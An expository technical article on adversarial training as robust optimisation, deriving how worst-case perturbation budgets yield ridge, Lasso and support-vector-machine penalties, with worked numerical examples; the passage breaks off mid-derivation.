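# Adversarial training as robust optimisation: local stability, regularisation and why it helps against small perturbations

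## Classifiers, small perturbations and worst-case optimisation

Adversarial training is a way to train a machine-learning model so that small changes to its inputs have little effect on its outputs. Ordinary training adjusts the model to reduce its error on a set of examples. Adversarial training first replaces each example with the nearby version, within a small fixed distance, that gives the current model the highest error, and then adjusts the model to reduce its error on that version. This worst case depends on the model, so the procedure has to search for it again each time the model changes. Interest in the method grew after 2013, when researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could make image-recognition networks misclassify images. The mathematics comes from robust optimisation, an older field concerned with finding the solution that has the best worst-case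 outcome over a specified set of possible data.

### Scores, losses and margins

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input, which is a list of $d$ numbers, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$. For a greyscale photograph, these are the brightnesses of the pixels, say from 0 for black to 1 for white. With two possible labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a classifier usually computes a single number, the score $f(x)$, and outputs its sign. In a linear classifier, the score is $w \cdot x + b$, the sum of the inputs weighted by $w$, plus an offset $b$. A neural network computes its score through many layers, and $\theta$ stands for all its adjustable parameters. The inputs with score zero form the decision boundary.

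The score margin $y f(x)$ is positive when the classifier's answer is right, and it grows as the score moves further to the correct side of zero. "Margin" can also mean the distance from an input to the decision boundary. In this sense, the margin of a whole classifier is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point, as in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021).

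A loss turns the score into a measure of error. If $m$ is the score margin, the hinge loss is $\max(0, 1 - m)$ and the logistic loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. At $m = 2$, the hinge loss is 0 and the logistic loss is about 0.13. At $m = -1$, they are 2 and about 1.31. The squared loss $(f(x) - y)^2$ is more common in regression, where $y$ can be any number and the difference between $y$ and the prediction is called the residual.

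Ordinary training minimises the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the training examples. A flexible model can reach a low empirical risk and still do badly on new examples. The standard remedy is regularisation, which minimises the empirical risk plus a penalty on the size of the weights. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (Bertsimas and Copenhaver, 2014) gives the two classic cases for squared loss. Penalising the sum of squared weights gives ridge regression, and penalising the sum of their absolute values gives the Lasso, which analysts use when they want most weights to be exactly zero.

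### What a small perturbation is

A perturbation is a list of changes $\delta = (\delta_1, \dots, \delta_d)$ added to the input. A norm $\|\delta\|$ measures its size as a single number, and the choice of norm matters a good deal. For example, an image of 100 by 100 pixels has $d = 10{,}000$ inputs.

- The $\ell_\infty$ norm (maximum norm) is the largest change to any one pixel. A limit of 0.03 lets every pixel move at once, each by up to 0.03, which is less than 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.
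- The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. A limit of 3 has room for the same all-over change of 0.03, but also for turning nine black pixels white.
- The $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes. A limit of 3 has room for turning three black pixels white, or for a change of only 0.0003 across the whole image.

None of these norms models human perception well. Shifting a detailed photograph one pixel to the left can be a large perturbation in all three, yet nobody would notice. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defends the norms on the narrower ground that they make the attacker's power explicit and reproducible.

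### Optimising against an uncertainty set

Suppose a workshop has 120 kg of steel and wants to make as many metres of pipe as it can. If each metre takes $a$ kg, it maximises the length $z$ subject to $az \le 120$. This is a linear programme (a linear quantity to maximise under linear constraints). With $a = 3$, the workshop can make 40 metres.

Now suppose the workshop knows only that $a$ lies between 2.8 and 3.2. That interval is the uncertainty set, and the robust version of the problem requires $az \le 120$ for every $a$ in it. There are infinitely many such constraints, but for positive $z$ they all hold if the one with the largest $a$ does. So $3.2z \le 120$, and the answer falls to 37.5 metres. The workshop gives up 2.5 metres for a plan that works for every $a$ in the interval.

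The same reduction works in general. A constraint holds for every member of an uncertainty set exactly when it holds for the worst member, so each robust problem contains a smaller maximisation problem. In *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2008) treat tractability mainly as a question of how hard this inner problem is. For linear constraints, it is easy under most uncertainty sets of practical interest. Convex problems are usually tractable, but their robust versions are in general intractable. The paper also notes that uncertainty in the objective needs no separate theory, because one can add a variable $t$, require the worst value of the objective to be at most $t$, and minimise $t$. The result is a minimum over decisions of a maximum over data.

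This formulation uses no probabilities, and a portfolio example in the same survey gives some idea of how much that matters. The example trades expected return against the chance of losing money, using ten assets and 300 past monthly returns. Solving eight instances of the exact probabilistic problem took about 5.2 hours, while solving 600 robust versions took under ten minutes. The exact solutions were better on the original data, but compared with the robust solutions for two of the three uncertainty sets, they cut the probability of loss by at most around 2–3%. When the returns were randomly disturbed by up to 2%, at least one of the robust approaches always beat the exact solutions. This result comes from a single random trial, which the survey describes as typical.

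### How far a perturbation can move a score

With many uncertain numbers instead of one, the inner problem becomes: given weights $w$, how large can $w \cdot \delta$ get if $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$? The answer uses the dual norm of $w$, the largest inner product of $w$ with any vector of norm at most one:

$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|u\| \le 1} w \cdot u.$$

Every $\delta$ of norm at most $\varepsilon$ is $\varepsilon$ times some $u$ of norm at most one. Hence

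$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} w \cdot \delta \;=\; \varepsilon \max_{\|u\| \le 1} w \cdot u \;=\; \varepsilon \|w\|_*.$$

Flipping the sign of $\delta$ shows that the minimum is $-\varepsilon \|w\|_*$. This is barely more than the definition of the dual norm, but it is useful because the dual norm has a simple formula in the cases that matter.

For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, each term $w_i \delta_i$ is at most $\varepsilon |w_i|$, so the sum is at most $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. The perturbation reaches this bound by moving every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight, so the dual of $\ell_\infty$ is $\ell_1$. For the $\ell_1$ norm, applying the whole perturbation to the input whose weight is largest in absolute value gives the maximum, $\varepsilon \max_i |w_i|$, so the dual of $\ell_1$ is $\ell_\infty$. The $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual, by the Cauchy–Schwarz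 inequality, and the maximising perturbation points along $w$. All three are instances of Hölder's inequality, which pairs $\ell_p$ with $\ell_q$ whenever $1/p + 1/q = 1$.

Take the image with 10,000 pixels again and a linear classifier whose weights all have size 0.01, some positive and some negative. Their absolute values sum to 100. An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation with $\varepsilon = 0.03$ can then shift the score by

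$$0.03 \times 100 = 3,$$

although no pixel moves by more than 0.03. That is enough to turn a score margin of 2 into one of $-1$. Random noise of the same size does almost nothing by comparison. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.03 on the toss of a coin, the changes mostly cancel, and the shift has a standard deviation of only 0.03. The worst perturbation is a hundred times as effective because all its changes push the same way.

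The identity also gives an input's distance to the boundary. A perturbation has to shift the score by at least $|f(x)|$ to change the answer, so for a linear classifier the distance is $|f(x)| / \|w\|_*$. In the example, an input with score 2 lies 0.02 from the boundary in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and 2 in the $\ell_2$ norm. The robust margin, the smallest score margin over all allowed perturbations of the training examples, is the ordinary smallest score margin minus $\varepsilon \|w\|_*$.

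Neural networks are not linear, but two versions of the argument carry over. The first uses a Lipschitz constant, a number $L$ such that $|f(x') - f(x)| \le L \|x' - x\|$ for all pairs of inputs. (For a linear score the smallest such number is exactly $\|w\|_*$.) If the score margin at $x$ exceeds $L\varepsilon$, it is proven that no perturbation of norm up to $\varepsilon$ can change the answer. This proof is often useless in practice because, as Zhao points out, a constant that holds over the whole input space tends to be much too large. The second version is an approximation that relies on a smooth function being nearly linear over short distances, with its gradient (the list of its rates of change in each input) in the role of $w$. The loss at $x$ can then rise by roughly $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of its gradient. For networks, it is not obvious how short the distance must be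 for this to hold.

### The objective of adversarial training

Given training examples $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$, adversarial training solves

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

The formula selects the parameters that minimise the average loss when every example has been moved, within distance $\varepsilon$, to wherever its loss is largest. The inner maximisation is the search for these perturbations with the parameters held fixed. The labels stay the same, so the formula assumes that no allowed perturbation changes the correct label. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) also interprets adversarial training as a kind of smoothing, meant to fit one label to the whole neighbourhood of each example.

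For a linear classifier, the dual-norm identity gives an exact solution to the inner maximisation. The hinge and logistic losses never increase as the score margin grows, so the worst perturbation is the one that lowers the margin most, and the worst loss is the ordinary loss evaluated at $y f(x) - \varepsilon \|w\|_*$. In the running example, an input with score margin 2 has hinge loss 0 before the perturbation and 2 after it. With squared loss, as in *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019), the worst perturbation increases the size of the residual from $|r|$ to $|r| + \varepsilon \|w\|_*$, so the worst loss is $(|r| + \varepsilon \|w\|_*)^2$.

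Neural networks generally have no such formula. In practice, a program searches for a bad perturbation by following the gradient of the loss, but it may not find the worst one. The loss at the perturbation it finds is a lower bound on the inner maximum, and a failed search does not prove that the model is robust.

The corresponding quantity for fresh data is the adversarial risk, the expected loss when every input is replaced by its worst allowed perturbation. Researchers more often report accuracies. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the worst perturbation allowed or the worst one found. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because leaving the input unchanged is always allowed.

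### Other things called stability and robustness

Adversarial training is meant to make a model locally stable, so that its output or loss changes little when its input moves a small distance. The terms "stability" and "robust" also have other meanings in learning theory and statistics, respectively.

Algorithmic stability is a property of the training procedure. A procedure is $\gamma$-uniformly stable if replacing one training example and retraining changes the loss by at most $\gamma$ on every test point, whatever the data set and whichever example is replaced. Zhao shows that $\gamma$ then bounds the expected gap between the loss on fresh data and the loss on the training data. He also gives a standard case in which the loss has curvature at least $\alpha$ in the parameters and Lipschitz constant $L$, so minimising the empirical risk is stable with $\gamma \le 4L^2/(\alpha n)$. With $L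 = 1$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and 10,000 examples, this bound is 0.004. But $L$ here limits how fast the loss changes with the parameters, not with the inputs.

Neither kind of stability implies the other. A procedure that ignores its data and always outputs the same jagged classifier has perfect algorithmic stability, but that classifier may have almost no local stability. Conversely, a procedure might output a classifier that gives the first training label to every input. Perturbing an input then never changes the prediction, but replacing the first training example can change every prediction.

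Robust statistics deals with samples in which some entries are badly wrong. In the usual model, due to Peter Huber, a small fraction of the data comes from an arbitrary distribution, and the task is to estimate the properties of the rest. The median can still do this, but a single extreme point can shift the mean by any amount. Huber warned that the word "robust" has many, sometimes inconsistent, connotations. *The Trimmed Lasso* (Bertsimas, Copenhaver and Mazumder, 2017) takes up this remark and describes several methods from robust statistics as "min-min" problems, in contrast to the "min-max" problems of robust optimisation. Least trimmed squares, for instance, fits a regression while discarding a fixed number of the largest residuals, so the minimisation is over both the model and the points to ignore.

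Least trimmed squares and worst-case optimisation treat an outlier very differently. For example, the squares of five residuals of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 10 sum to 104, and the outlier contributes 96% of that. Least trimmed squares with one discard removes the outlier and leaves a sum of 4. If a worst-case perturbation can instead lengthen each residual by 0.5, the sum rises to 119.25 and the outlier's share falls only slightly, to 92%.

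### One budget per example, or one for all

The objective above sets a per-example budget, $\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon$ for every $i$. This suits an attacker who perturbs inputs to the finished model one at a time. Much of the earlier work on regression and support vector machines (linear classifiers fitted with hinge loss and a penalty on the weights) limits the perturbation of the data set as a whole, for example by $\sum_i \|\delta_i\| \le C$. For regression, Bertsimas and Copenhaver collect all the inputs into one matrix and bound a single norm of the change to that matrix.

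With 1,000 examples and $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the per-example budgets add up to 30. A shared budget of $C = 30$ allows every perturbation that the separate budgets allow. It also allows many that they don't, such as moving one example by 30 and leaving the other 999 unchanged. This difference affects whether worst-case training is exactly equivalent to adding a penalty on the weights.

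## Penalties derived from worst-case data: regression and support vector machines, 1997 to 2009

In linear regression, assuming a limit on the combined size of the errors in the data leads to an exact penalty on the weights, and the derivation takes a few lines. The same is true of support vector machines, with one extra condition on the data.

### Least squares with an uncertain data matrix

Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the $n$ training inputs, $y$ the vector of targets and $w$ the weights. Ordinary least squares minimises $\|Xw - y\|_2$, the Euclidean length of the residual vector. In *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997) assumed that the analyst knows $X$ and $y$ only up to a bounded error, and looked for the weights that minimise the worst-case residual length.

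Suppose first that only $X$ is uncertain, and that the true matrix is $X + \Delta$ with $\|\Delta\| \le a$. The norm of a matrix here is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. With $r = Xw - y$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|(X+\Delta)w - y\|_2 \;\le\; \|r\|_2 + \|\Delta w\|_2 \;\le\; \|r\|_2 + a\|w\|_2.$$

A textbook section, *Robust approximation*, gives the disturbance that reaches this bound: $\Delta = a\, r w^\top / (\|r\|_2 \|w\|_2)$. It turns $w$ into a vector of length $a\|w\|_2$ that points along the existing residuals, so the two lengths add up. Therefore

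$$\max_{\|\Delta\| \le a} \|(X+\Delta)w - y\|_2 \;=\; \|Xw-y\|_2 + a\|w\|_2.$$

If $y$ is also uncertain and $a$ bounds the error in the combined matrix, the same argument applies to the longer vector $(w, -1)$, and the penalty becomes $a\sqrt{\|w\|_2^2+1}$.

Neither norm in this formula is squared, whereas ridge regression squares both. The solutions still coincide for a suitable choice of parameter. Where $w$ and $r$ are non-zero, setting the gradient of the robust objective to zero gives

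$$X^\top r + \lambda w = 0, \qquad \lambda = a\,\frac{\|r\|_2}{\|w\|_2},$$

which is the optimality condition for ridge regression with penalty $\lambda\|w\|_2^2$. The practical difference is that the analyst chooses $a$, a statement about measurement error, and $\lambda$ comes out of the calculation. El Ghaoui and Lebret count this among the method's advantages, together with an exact bound on the robustness of the solution. Their algorithm costs about as much as one singular value decomposition of the data matrix.

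For example, with two training examples of a single input each, $X = (3, 4)$ and $y = (5.2, 8.6)$, least squares gives $w = 2$. With $a = 3$ the robust solution is $w = 1.85$, which is also the ridge solution for $\lambda \approx 2.03$. At $a = 4.98$ the robust solution is exactly zero, which is reasonable because $X$ has length 5 and a disturbance of this size can remove almost all of it. Ridge regression reaches zero only as $\lambda$ goes to infinity.

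### Average noise and worst-case noise

Random errors also lead to ridge regression, but by a different route. If a random matrix $U$ with mean zero disturbs the inputs, *Robust approximation* shows that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|(X+U)w-y\|_2^2 = \|Xw-y\|_2^2 + w^\top P w, \qquad P = \mathbb{E}[U^\top U].$$

With uncorrelated entries of variance $\sigma^2$, the extra term is $n\sigma^2\|w\|_2^2$, an ordinary ridge penalty with a fixed coefficient.

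A perturbation $\delta$ changes the squared residual on a single example from $r^2$ to $r^2 + 2r(w\cdot\delta) + (w\cdot\delta)^2$. Random noise makes the middle term positive as often as negative, so it averages to zero, whereas an adversary always makes it positive. Suppose the image classifier from the previous section, with 10,000 weights of size 0.01, has a residual of 1. Moving each pixel up or down by 0.03 at random raises the expected squared error from 1 to 1.0009, while the worst perturbation within the same limit raises it to 16. In general, for small perturbations, the average increase in squared error grows with the square of the perturbation's size, while the worst-case increase grows in proportion to the size.

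Methods that protect against the worst case give up some accuracy on ordinary data. In one numerical example in *Robust approximation*, with 50 equations and 20 unknowns, two uncertain parameters varied the data matrix by roughly 10%. Over 100,000 random draws of those parameters, the residual of the least-squares solution ranged from about 0.52 to 4.9, while that of the robust solution ranged only from 2.0 to 2.6. The robust solution avoided the largest residuals, but its smallest residual was about four times that of least squares. A ridge solution also varied far less than least squares. *Robust Least Squares Methods Under Bounded Data Uncertainties* (2013) describes the average performance of worst-case methods as usually unsatisfactory. That seems too strong as a generalisation, because performance depends on how closely the chosen uncertainty set matches the errors that occur.

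For neural networks the random case is only approximately a penalty. It was already common to add fresh noise to each input during training when Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out its effect. (Tikhonov regularisation is the general family to which ridge regression belongs.) Let the noise $\xi$ have mean zero and uncorrelated components of variance $\eta^2$. Expanding the score to second order and averaging over the noise gives

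$$\mathbb{E}\,(f(x+\xi)-y)^2 \approx (f(x)-y)^2 + \eta^2\Big(\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2 + (f(x)-y)\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}\Big).$$

The curvature term can be arbitrarily negative, so minimising this expression directly could drive it to minus infinity. Bishop removes the term by considering the minimum, where the network's output for each input is the average target for that input, up to an error of order $\eta^2$. The factor $f(x)-y$, averaged over the targets, is then also of order $\eta^2$, even if individual residuals are large, so the whole term is negligible. This leaves a penalty on the squared gradient, $\eta^2\|\nabla f\|_2^2$.

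This argument assumes small noise, a large data set and a network flexible enough to match the average target at every input. A linear score requires none of these assumptions, because its curvature is zero and its gradient is $w$ everywhere. With the cross-entropy loss (the logistic loss, for a network that outputs a probability $p$), the penalty is proportional to $\|\nabla p\|_2^2/(p(1-p))$. If $p$ is the logistic function of a score $f$, this equals $p(1-p)\|\nabla f\|_2^2$. Noise therefore penalises steep scores mostly where $p$ is near $1/2$, and hardly at all where $p$ is close to 0 or 1.

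### The Lasso as protection against errors in each feature

The penalty also depends on which errors the budget ties together. A single limit on the whole matrix gave the $\ell_2$ norm of the weights. *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008), by Huan Xu, Constantine Caramanis and Shie Mannor, instead limits each feature separately, where a feature is one column of $X$, the values of one input across all examples. If column $j$ can change by a vector $\delta_j$ with $\|\delta_j\|_2 \le c_j$, the list of residuals becomes $r + \sum_j w_j\delta_j$. Its length is greatest when every $w_j\delta_j$ points along $r$, and hence

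$$\max \Big\|r + \sum_j w_j\delta_j\Big\|_2 = \|Xw-y\|_2 + \sum_j c_j|w_j|.$$

The penalty is now a weighted sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The resulting problem is the Lasso with an unsquared residual, often called the square-root Lasso. Later work also derived it from a Wasserstein ball. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) restates the result that changing the parameter turns the square-root Lasso into the usual Lasso.

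The Lasso sets many weights exactly to zero, and the robust formulation explains which ones. At the optimum, weight $j$ can be zero only if

$$|x_j \cdot r| \le c_j\|r\|_2,$$

where $x_j$ is the $j$th column, and if the inequality is strict the weight must be zero. The right-hand side is exactly the largest change that an allowed disturbance of the column can make to $x_j\cdot r$. So a feature drops out when some allowed disturbance could erase its whole association with the residuals. For example, if the residuals have length 10 and $c_j = 0.5$, the disturbance can change the association by up to 5. A feature with an association of 4 gets no weight.

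*A First Course in Sparse Optimization* describes this more loosely, as a strategy of relying on the most stable features. That is slightly misleading, because with equal budgets the adversary can disturb every feature equally. The features that keep nonzero weights are those whose association with the response is strong enough to withstand the disturbance. The 2008 work also used robustness to prove that the Lasso is consistent, and its three authors then tried this kind of argument on classifiers.

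### Robust classifiers before the equivalence

Several groups had already built worst-case classifiers, but mostly by adding robustness to a classifier that had its own penalty. In the robust support vector machines of Shivaswamy and colleagues (2006), an adversary could move each example within a ball around it. According to Ginodi's *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2010), this adversary does best by moving the example perpendicular to the decision boundary.

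Globerson and Roweis (2006) used a different adversary, which deletes a fixed number of features from each input, choosing those that contribute most to a correct score. Training against it discourages the classifier from depending on a few very informative features. For example, a spam filter that relies on two telltale words becomes useless once spammers stop using them.

Bhattacharyya (2004) related one robust formulation to the penalised support vector machine. According to Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2009), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, the result was hard to interpret because Bhattacharyya's loss function did not bound the number of classification errors. They also mention Lanckriet and colleagues (2002), who added a regularising term to the estimate of the data's covariance rather than to the objective. None of this work had shown that the ordinary penalty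 of a support vector machine is a worst-case loss.

### The theorem for support vector machines

Xu and colleagues define the allowed disturbances in two stages. They start with an atomic uncertainty set $\mathcal{N}_0$, which contains the disturbances allowed for a single example if it receives the entire budget. The set must contain zero, and for every $w$ the largest value of $w\cdot\delta$ over the set must be finite and equal to the largest value of $-w\cdot\delta$. Every norm ball or ellipsoid centred at the origin meets these conditions.

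A sublinear aggregated uncertainty set $\mathcal{N}$ then says how the examples share the budget. It lies between two extremes, $\mathcal{N}^- \subseteq \mathcal{N} \subseteq \mathcal{N}^+$:

- In $\mathcal{N}^-$, one example receives a disturbance from $\mathcal{N}_0$ and all others stay where they are.
- In $\mathcal{N}^+$, example $i$ receives $\alpha_i\delta_i$, where each $\delta_i$ comes from $\mathcal{N}_0$ and the fractions $\alpha_i \ge 0$ sum to one.

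The shared budget $\sum_i\|\delta_i\| \le C$ is the main example. Here $\mathcal{N}_0$ is the ball of radius $C$.

The theorem concerns the total hinge loss, not the average. Call the data non-separable if no linear classifier gets every training label right. For non-separable data, any such $\mathcal{N}$ and any $(w,b)$,

$$\sup_{(\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n)\in\mathcal{N}} \sum_{i=1}^n \max\big(0,\,1-y_i(w\cdot(x_i-\delta_i)+b)\big) \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^n \max(0,\,1-m_i) + S,$$

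where $m_i = y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)$ is the undisturbed score margin and $S = \sup_{\delta\in\mathcal{N}_0} w\cdot\delta$.

The left side cannot exceed the right, even for the larger set $\mathcal{N}^+$. If an example receives a fraction $\alpha_i$ of the budget, its score margin falls by at most $\alpha_i S$. The hinge loss rises by at most one unit for each unit of lost margin, so the example's loss also rises by at most $\alpha_i S$. The fractions sum to one, so the total loss rises by at most $S$. This half of the proof holds for any data.

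The other direction uses the smaller set $\mathcal{N}^-$. Because the data are non-separable, every $(w,b)$ leaves at least one example $t$ with a negative score margin. Its hinge loss is already positive, so each unit decrease in the margin adds exactly one unit of loss. If the adversary uses the whole budget on $t$, the total loss rises by $S$.

The two extremes therefore give the same worst-case loss, as does every set between them, so the adversary gains nothing from being able to spread its budget. Because the equality holds for every $(w,b)$, adding any function of $w$ and $b$ to both sides and minimising gives two equivalent problems.

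With a shared budget, $S = C\|w\|_*$ by the dual-norm identity, and the corollary is

$$\min_{w,b}\;\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le C}\;\sum_i \max\big(0,\,1-y_i(w\cdot(x_i-\delta_i)+b)\big) \;=\; \min_{w,b}\; C\|w\|_* + \sum_i\max(0,\,1-m_i).$$

For the Euclidean norm, the right side is the support vector machine objective with an unsquared penalty. The usual version squares the norm, but, as with ridge regression, changing the coefficient converts one into the other. Bertsimas and Fertis found the linear result independently in 2008.

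The corollary gives the penalty coefficient a physical meaning. If 1,000 measurements have errors of average size 0.03, the errors total 30, so $C = 30$ is a reasonable choice without cross-validation (trying several values on held-out data). If the total disturbance is random, setting $C$ to its 95th percentile makes the penalised objective an upper bound on the disturbed loss with probability at least 95%. If the errors are larger in some directions than in others, $\mathcal{N}_0$ should be an ellipsoid, with a matching penalty. Xu and colleagues use this to explain why rescaling all features to a similar variance often helps.

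### Why the data must be non-separable

For the classifier $w=1$, $b=0$ in one dimension, with $C=1$, the formula adds a penalty of 1. An example at $x=-1$ with label $+1$ has a hinge loss of 2. The adversary moves it to $-2$ and the loss rises to 3, which matches the formula. An example at $x=10$ with label $+1$ has a loss of 0. The adversary can move it no lower than 9, where the loss is still 0 because the hinge loss is flat in this range, but the formula gives 1.

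For a particular $(w,b)$, the proof requires only that one example has a score margin of at most 1, which is a weaker condition than non-separability. But if the data are separable, some classifiers have no such example, and the two minimisation problems can then have different solutions. Suppose some line separates the training data with every point further than $C$ from it. Multiplying $w$ and $b$ by a large enough number brings every worst-case score margin above 1, so the robust loss is zero for that line and for every other line with the same property. The penalised objective still ranks some of these classifiers above others, because it includes a penalty on the size of $w$. In this case, the familiar preference for a wide margin therefore comes from the penalty, and the shared-budget adversary doesn't reproduce it.

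The flat part of the loss also matters when the noise is random. Ginodi studied an intermediate case in which the adversary chooses the covariance of Gaussian noise around each example, subject to a limit $\sigma^2$ on its total variance, and the classifier pays the expected hinge loss. The adversary's best choice is to put all the variance along $w$. With $s = \sigma\|w\|_2$, the expected loss is

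$$(1-m)\,\Phi\!\Big(\frac{1-m}{s}\Big) + s\,\varphi\!\Big(\frac{1-m}{s}\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the standard normal distribution function and density. With $s=1$, the example at $x=-1$ has an expected loss of about 2.01, compared with 3 in the worst case. On a straight stretch of the loss, upward and downward shifts cancel. Noise costs most at the kink, $m=1$, where the expected loss rises from 0 to 0.40. In Ginodi's experiments, classifiers trained this way performed as well as support vector machines and in some cases slightly better.

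### The shared budget and the box around it

A box-type uncertainty set, such as one defined by per-example budgets, lets each example's disturbance vary independently within its own set. The smallest box that contains the shared-budget set must let every example move by $C$, because the shared budget allows any one of them to move that far. All $n$ examples can then move by $C$ at once, so the total disturbance can reach $nC$, and the corresponding penalty coefficient can be as large. With 1,000 examples and $C=30$, the maximum total disturbance rises from 30 to 30,000.

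Xu and colleagues conclude that box-type formulations are too conservative. They use this to explain why, as Trafalis and Gilbert (2007) observed, ordinary penalised classifiers often outperform box-type robust ones when the disturbance is neutral noise. The factor of $n$, however, comes from requiring the box to contain the shared-budget set. A box with a budget of $C/n$ for each example lies inside that set, so its adversary is weaker. Adversarial training usually uses such a small box, with its size set by how far one input can plausibly move. The corollary applies only to a shared budget, so it does not give the exact form of adversarial training for linear models.

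### Disturbances in feature space

Support vector machines can also draw curved boundaries. A feature map $\phi$ sends each input to a point in a space $\mathcal{H}$, possibly of infinite dimension, and the classifier is linear there. The algorithm computes only the kernel $k(x,x') = \phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$, never $\phi$ itself. The theorem still holds with $\phi(x_i)$ in place of $x_i$, so for non-separable data the kernel machine minimises the worst-case loss under a shared budget of disturbances in $\mathcal{H}$. But Xu and colleagues point out that with some popular kernels, including the Gaussian, the training data are always separable in $\mathcal{H}$. The penalised loss is then only an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

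A disturbance in $\mathcal{H}$ is also hard to picture, and no attacker can apply one directly. A lemma connects it to the input space. The squared distance between two feature points is

$$\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|^2 = k(x+\delta,x+\delta)+k(x,x)-2k(x+\delta,x).$$

If the squared distance between the feature points of $x$ and $x+\delta$ is at most $g(\|\delta\|_2^2)$, where $g$ is continuous and non-decreasing with $g(0)=0$, then moving an input by $\|\delta\|_2$ moves its feature point by at most $\sqrt{g(\|\delta\|_2^2)}$. For the Gaussian kernel $e^{-\|x-x'\|_2^2}$, the squared distance is exactly $2-2e^{-\|\delta\|_2^2}$. Moving an input by 0.1 therefore moves its feature point by about 0.141, so a classifier that withstands every feature disturbance of that size also withstands every input perturbation of size 0.1.

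The converse fails, because most points in a ball around $\phi(x)$ are not the features of any input. An appendix by Xu and colleagues wrongly states that, for kernels that depend only on distance, the largest score over the input ball equals the largest score over the feature ball. A counterexample is $w = -\phi(x)$, for which the largest score in the Gaussian example is about $-0.990$ over the input ball and $-0.859$ over the feature ball. The proof assumes that feature points can approximate any point of $\mathcal{H}$, but in general only their linear combinations can. The inequality that guarantees robustness to input perturbations still holds.

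Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, turned this one-sided relation into a training method. Adversarial training of a kernel model on its inputs has an inner maximisation that is generally intractable. They perturb the features instead, with a per-example budget $\|d\|_{\mathcal{H}} \le \varepsilon$, and use squared loss. The model is linear in its features, so the exact solution for linear models with squared loss carries over,

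$$\max_{\|d\|_{\mathcal{H}}\le\varepsilon}\big(y-f\cdot(\phi(x)+d)\big)^2 = \big(|y-f(x)|+\varepsilon\|f\|_{\mathcal{H}}\big)^2,$$

which is at least as large as the worst loss over all inputs whose features lie within $\varepsilon$ of $\phi(x)$.

To minimise the average of these terms, they use the identity

$$(p+q)^2 = \min_{0<\eta<1}\Big(\frac{p^2}{\eta}+\frac{q^2}{1-\eta}\Big), \qquad \text{with the minimum at } \eta=\frac{p}{p+q}.$$

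For fixed values of $\eta$, one per example, the problem is a kernel ridge regression with weighted examples. The algorithm alternates between solving that regression and updating $\eta$, and it usually converges within a few rounds.

The ridge coefficient in each round is the average of $\varepsilon|y_i-f(x_i)|/\|f\|_{\mathcal{H}} + \varepsilon^2$, so noisier data lead to a stronger penalty, as in the formula $\lambda = a\|r\|_2/\|w\|_2$ for least squares. This helps to explain the main theoretical result. If the true function has norm $R$ and the noise has size $\sigma$, then setting $\varepsilon$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, which does not require knowing $\sigma$, gives a bound on the squared error of order $\sigma R/\sqrt{n}$. Kernel ridge regression has the same rate only if its coefficient is proportional to $\sigma/R$, and otherwise the bound grows to $(\sigma^2+R^2)/\sqrt{n}$. Both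 bounds concern the error at the training inputs, not at new ones.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested robustness on the Abalone regression benchmark. The figures are shares of test variance explained ($R^2$), and a negative value means the model predicted worse than it would have by always predicting the mean.

| Training method | No attack | $\ell_2$ attack, 0.1 | $\ell_\infty$ attack, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
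| Kernel ridge, cross-validated | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature perturbation, $\varepsilon\propto 1/\sqrt n$ | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Feature perturbation, $\varepsilon=0.01$ | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature perturbation, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Input perturbation, $\ell_2$ | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
| Input perturbation, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

Oddly, training on input perturbations gave almost no protection against input attacks. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the feature version is easier to optimise. Another possibility is that the input-trained models were trained on weaker perturbations. The description of the experiment gives their training radius as 0.05, half the size of the strongest attacks, although the labels in the results give 0.1. The comparison with kernel ridge regression doesn't have this problem, and it shows a large gain under attack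 with no loss of performance on clean data.

### Test points as perturbed training points

The disturbances so far have been real, such as measurement errors or attacks. Xu and colleagues also apply the theorem to clean data, where training and test examples are drawn independently from one distribution. They treat each test point as a perturbed copy of a training point. If these perturbations are small, a classifier that withstands small perturbations should do about as well on the test points as on the training points.

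The proof goes as follows for a linear classifier. Draw $n$ test points, and pair a test point with a training point if they have the same label and lie within distance $c$ of each other, using each point at most once. For the paired points, the upper-bound half of the theorem limits the total test loss to the total training loss plus $cn\|w\|_2$. Each unpaired test point adds at most one error. Let $\gamma$ be the share of unpaired points. Then

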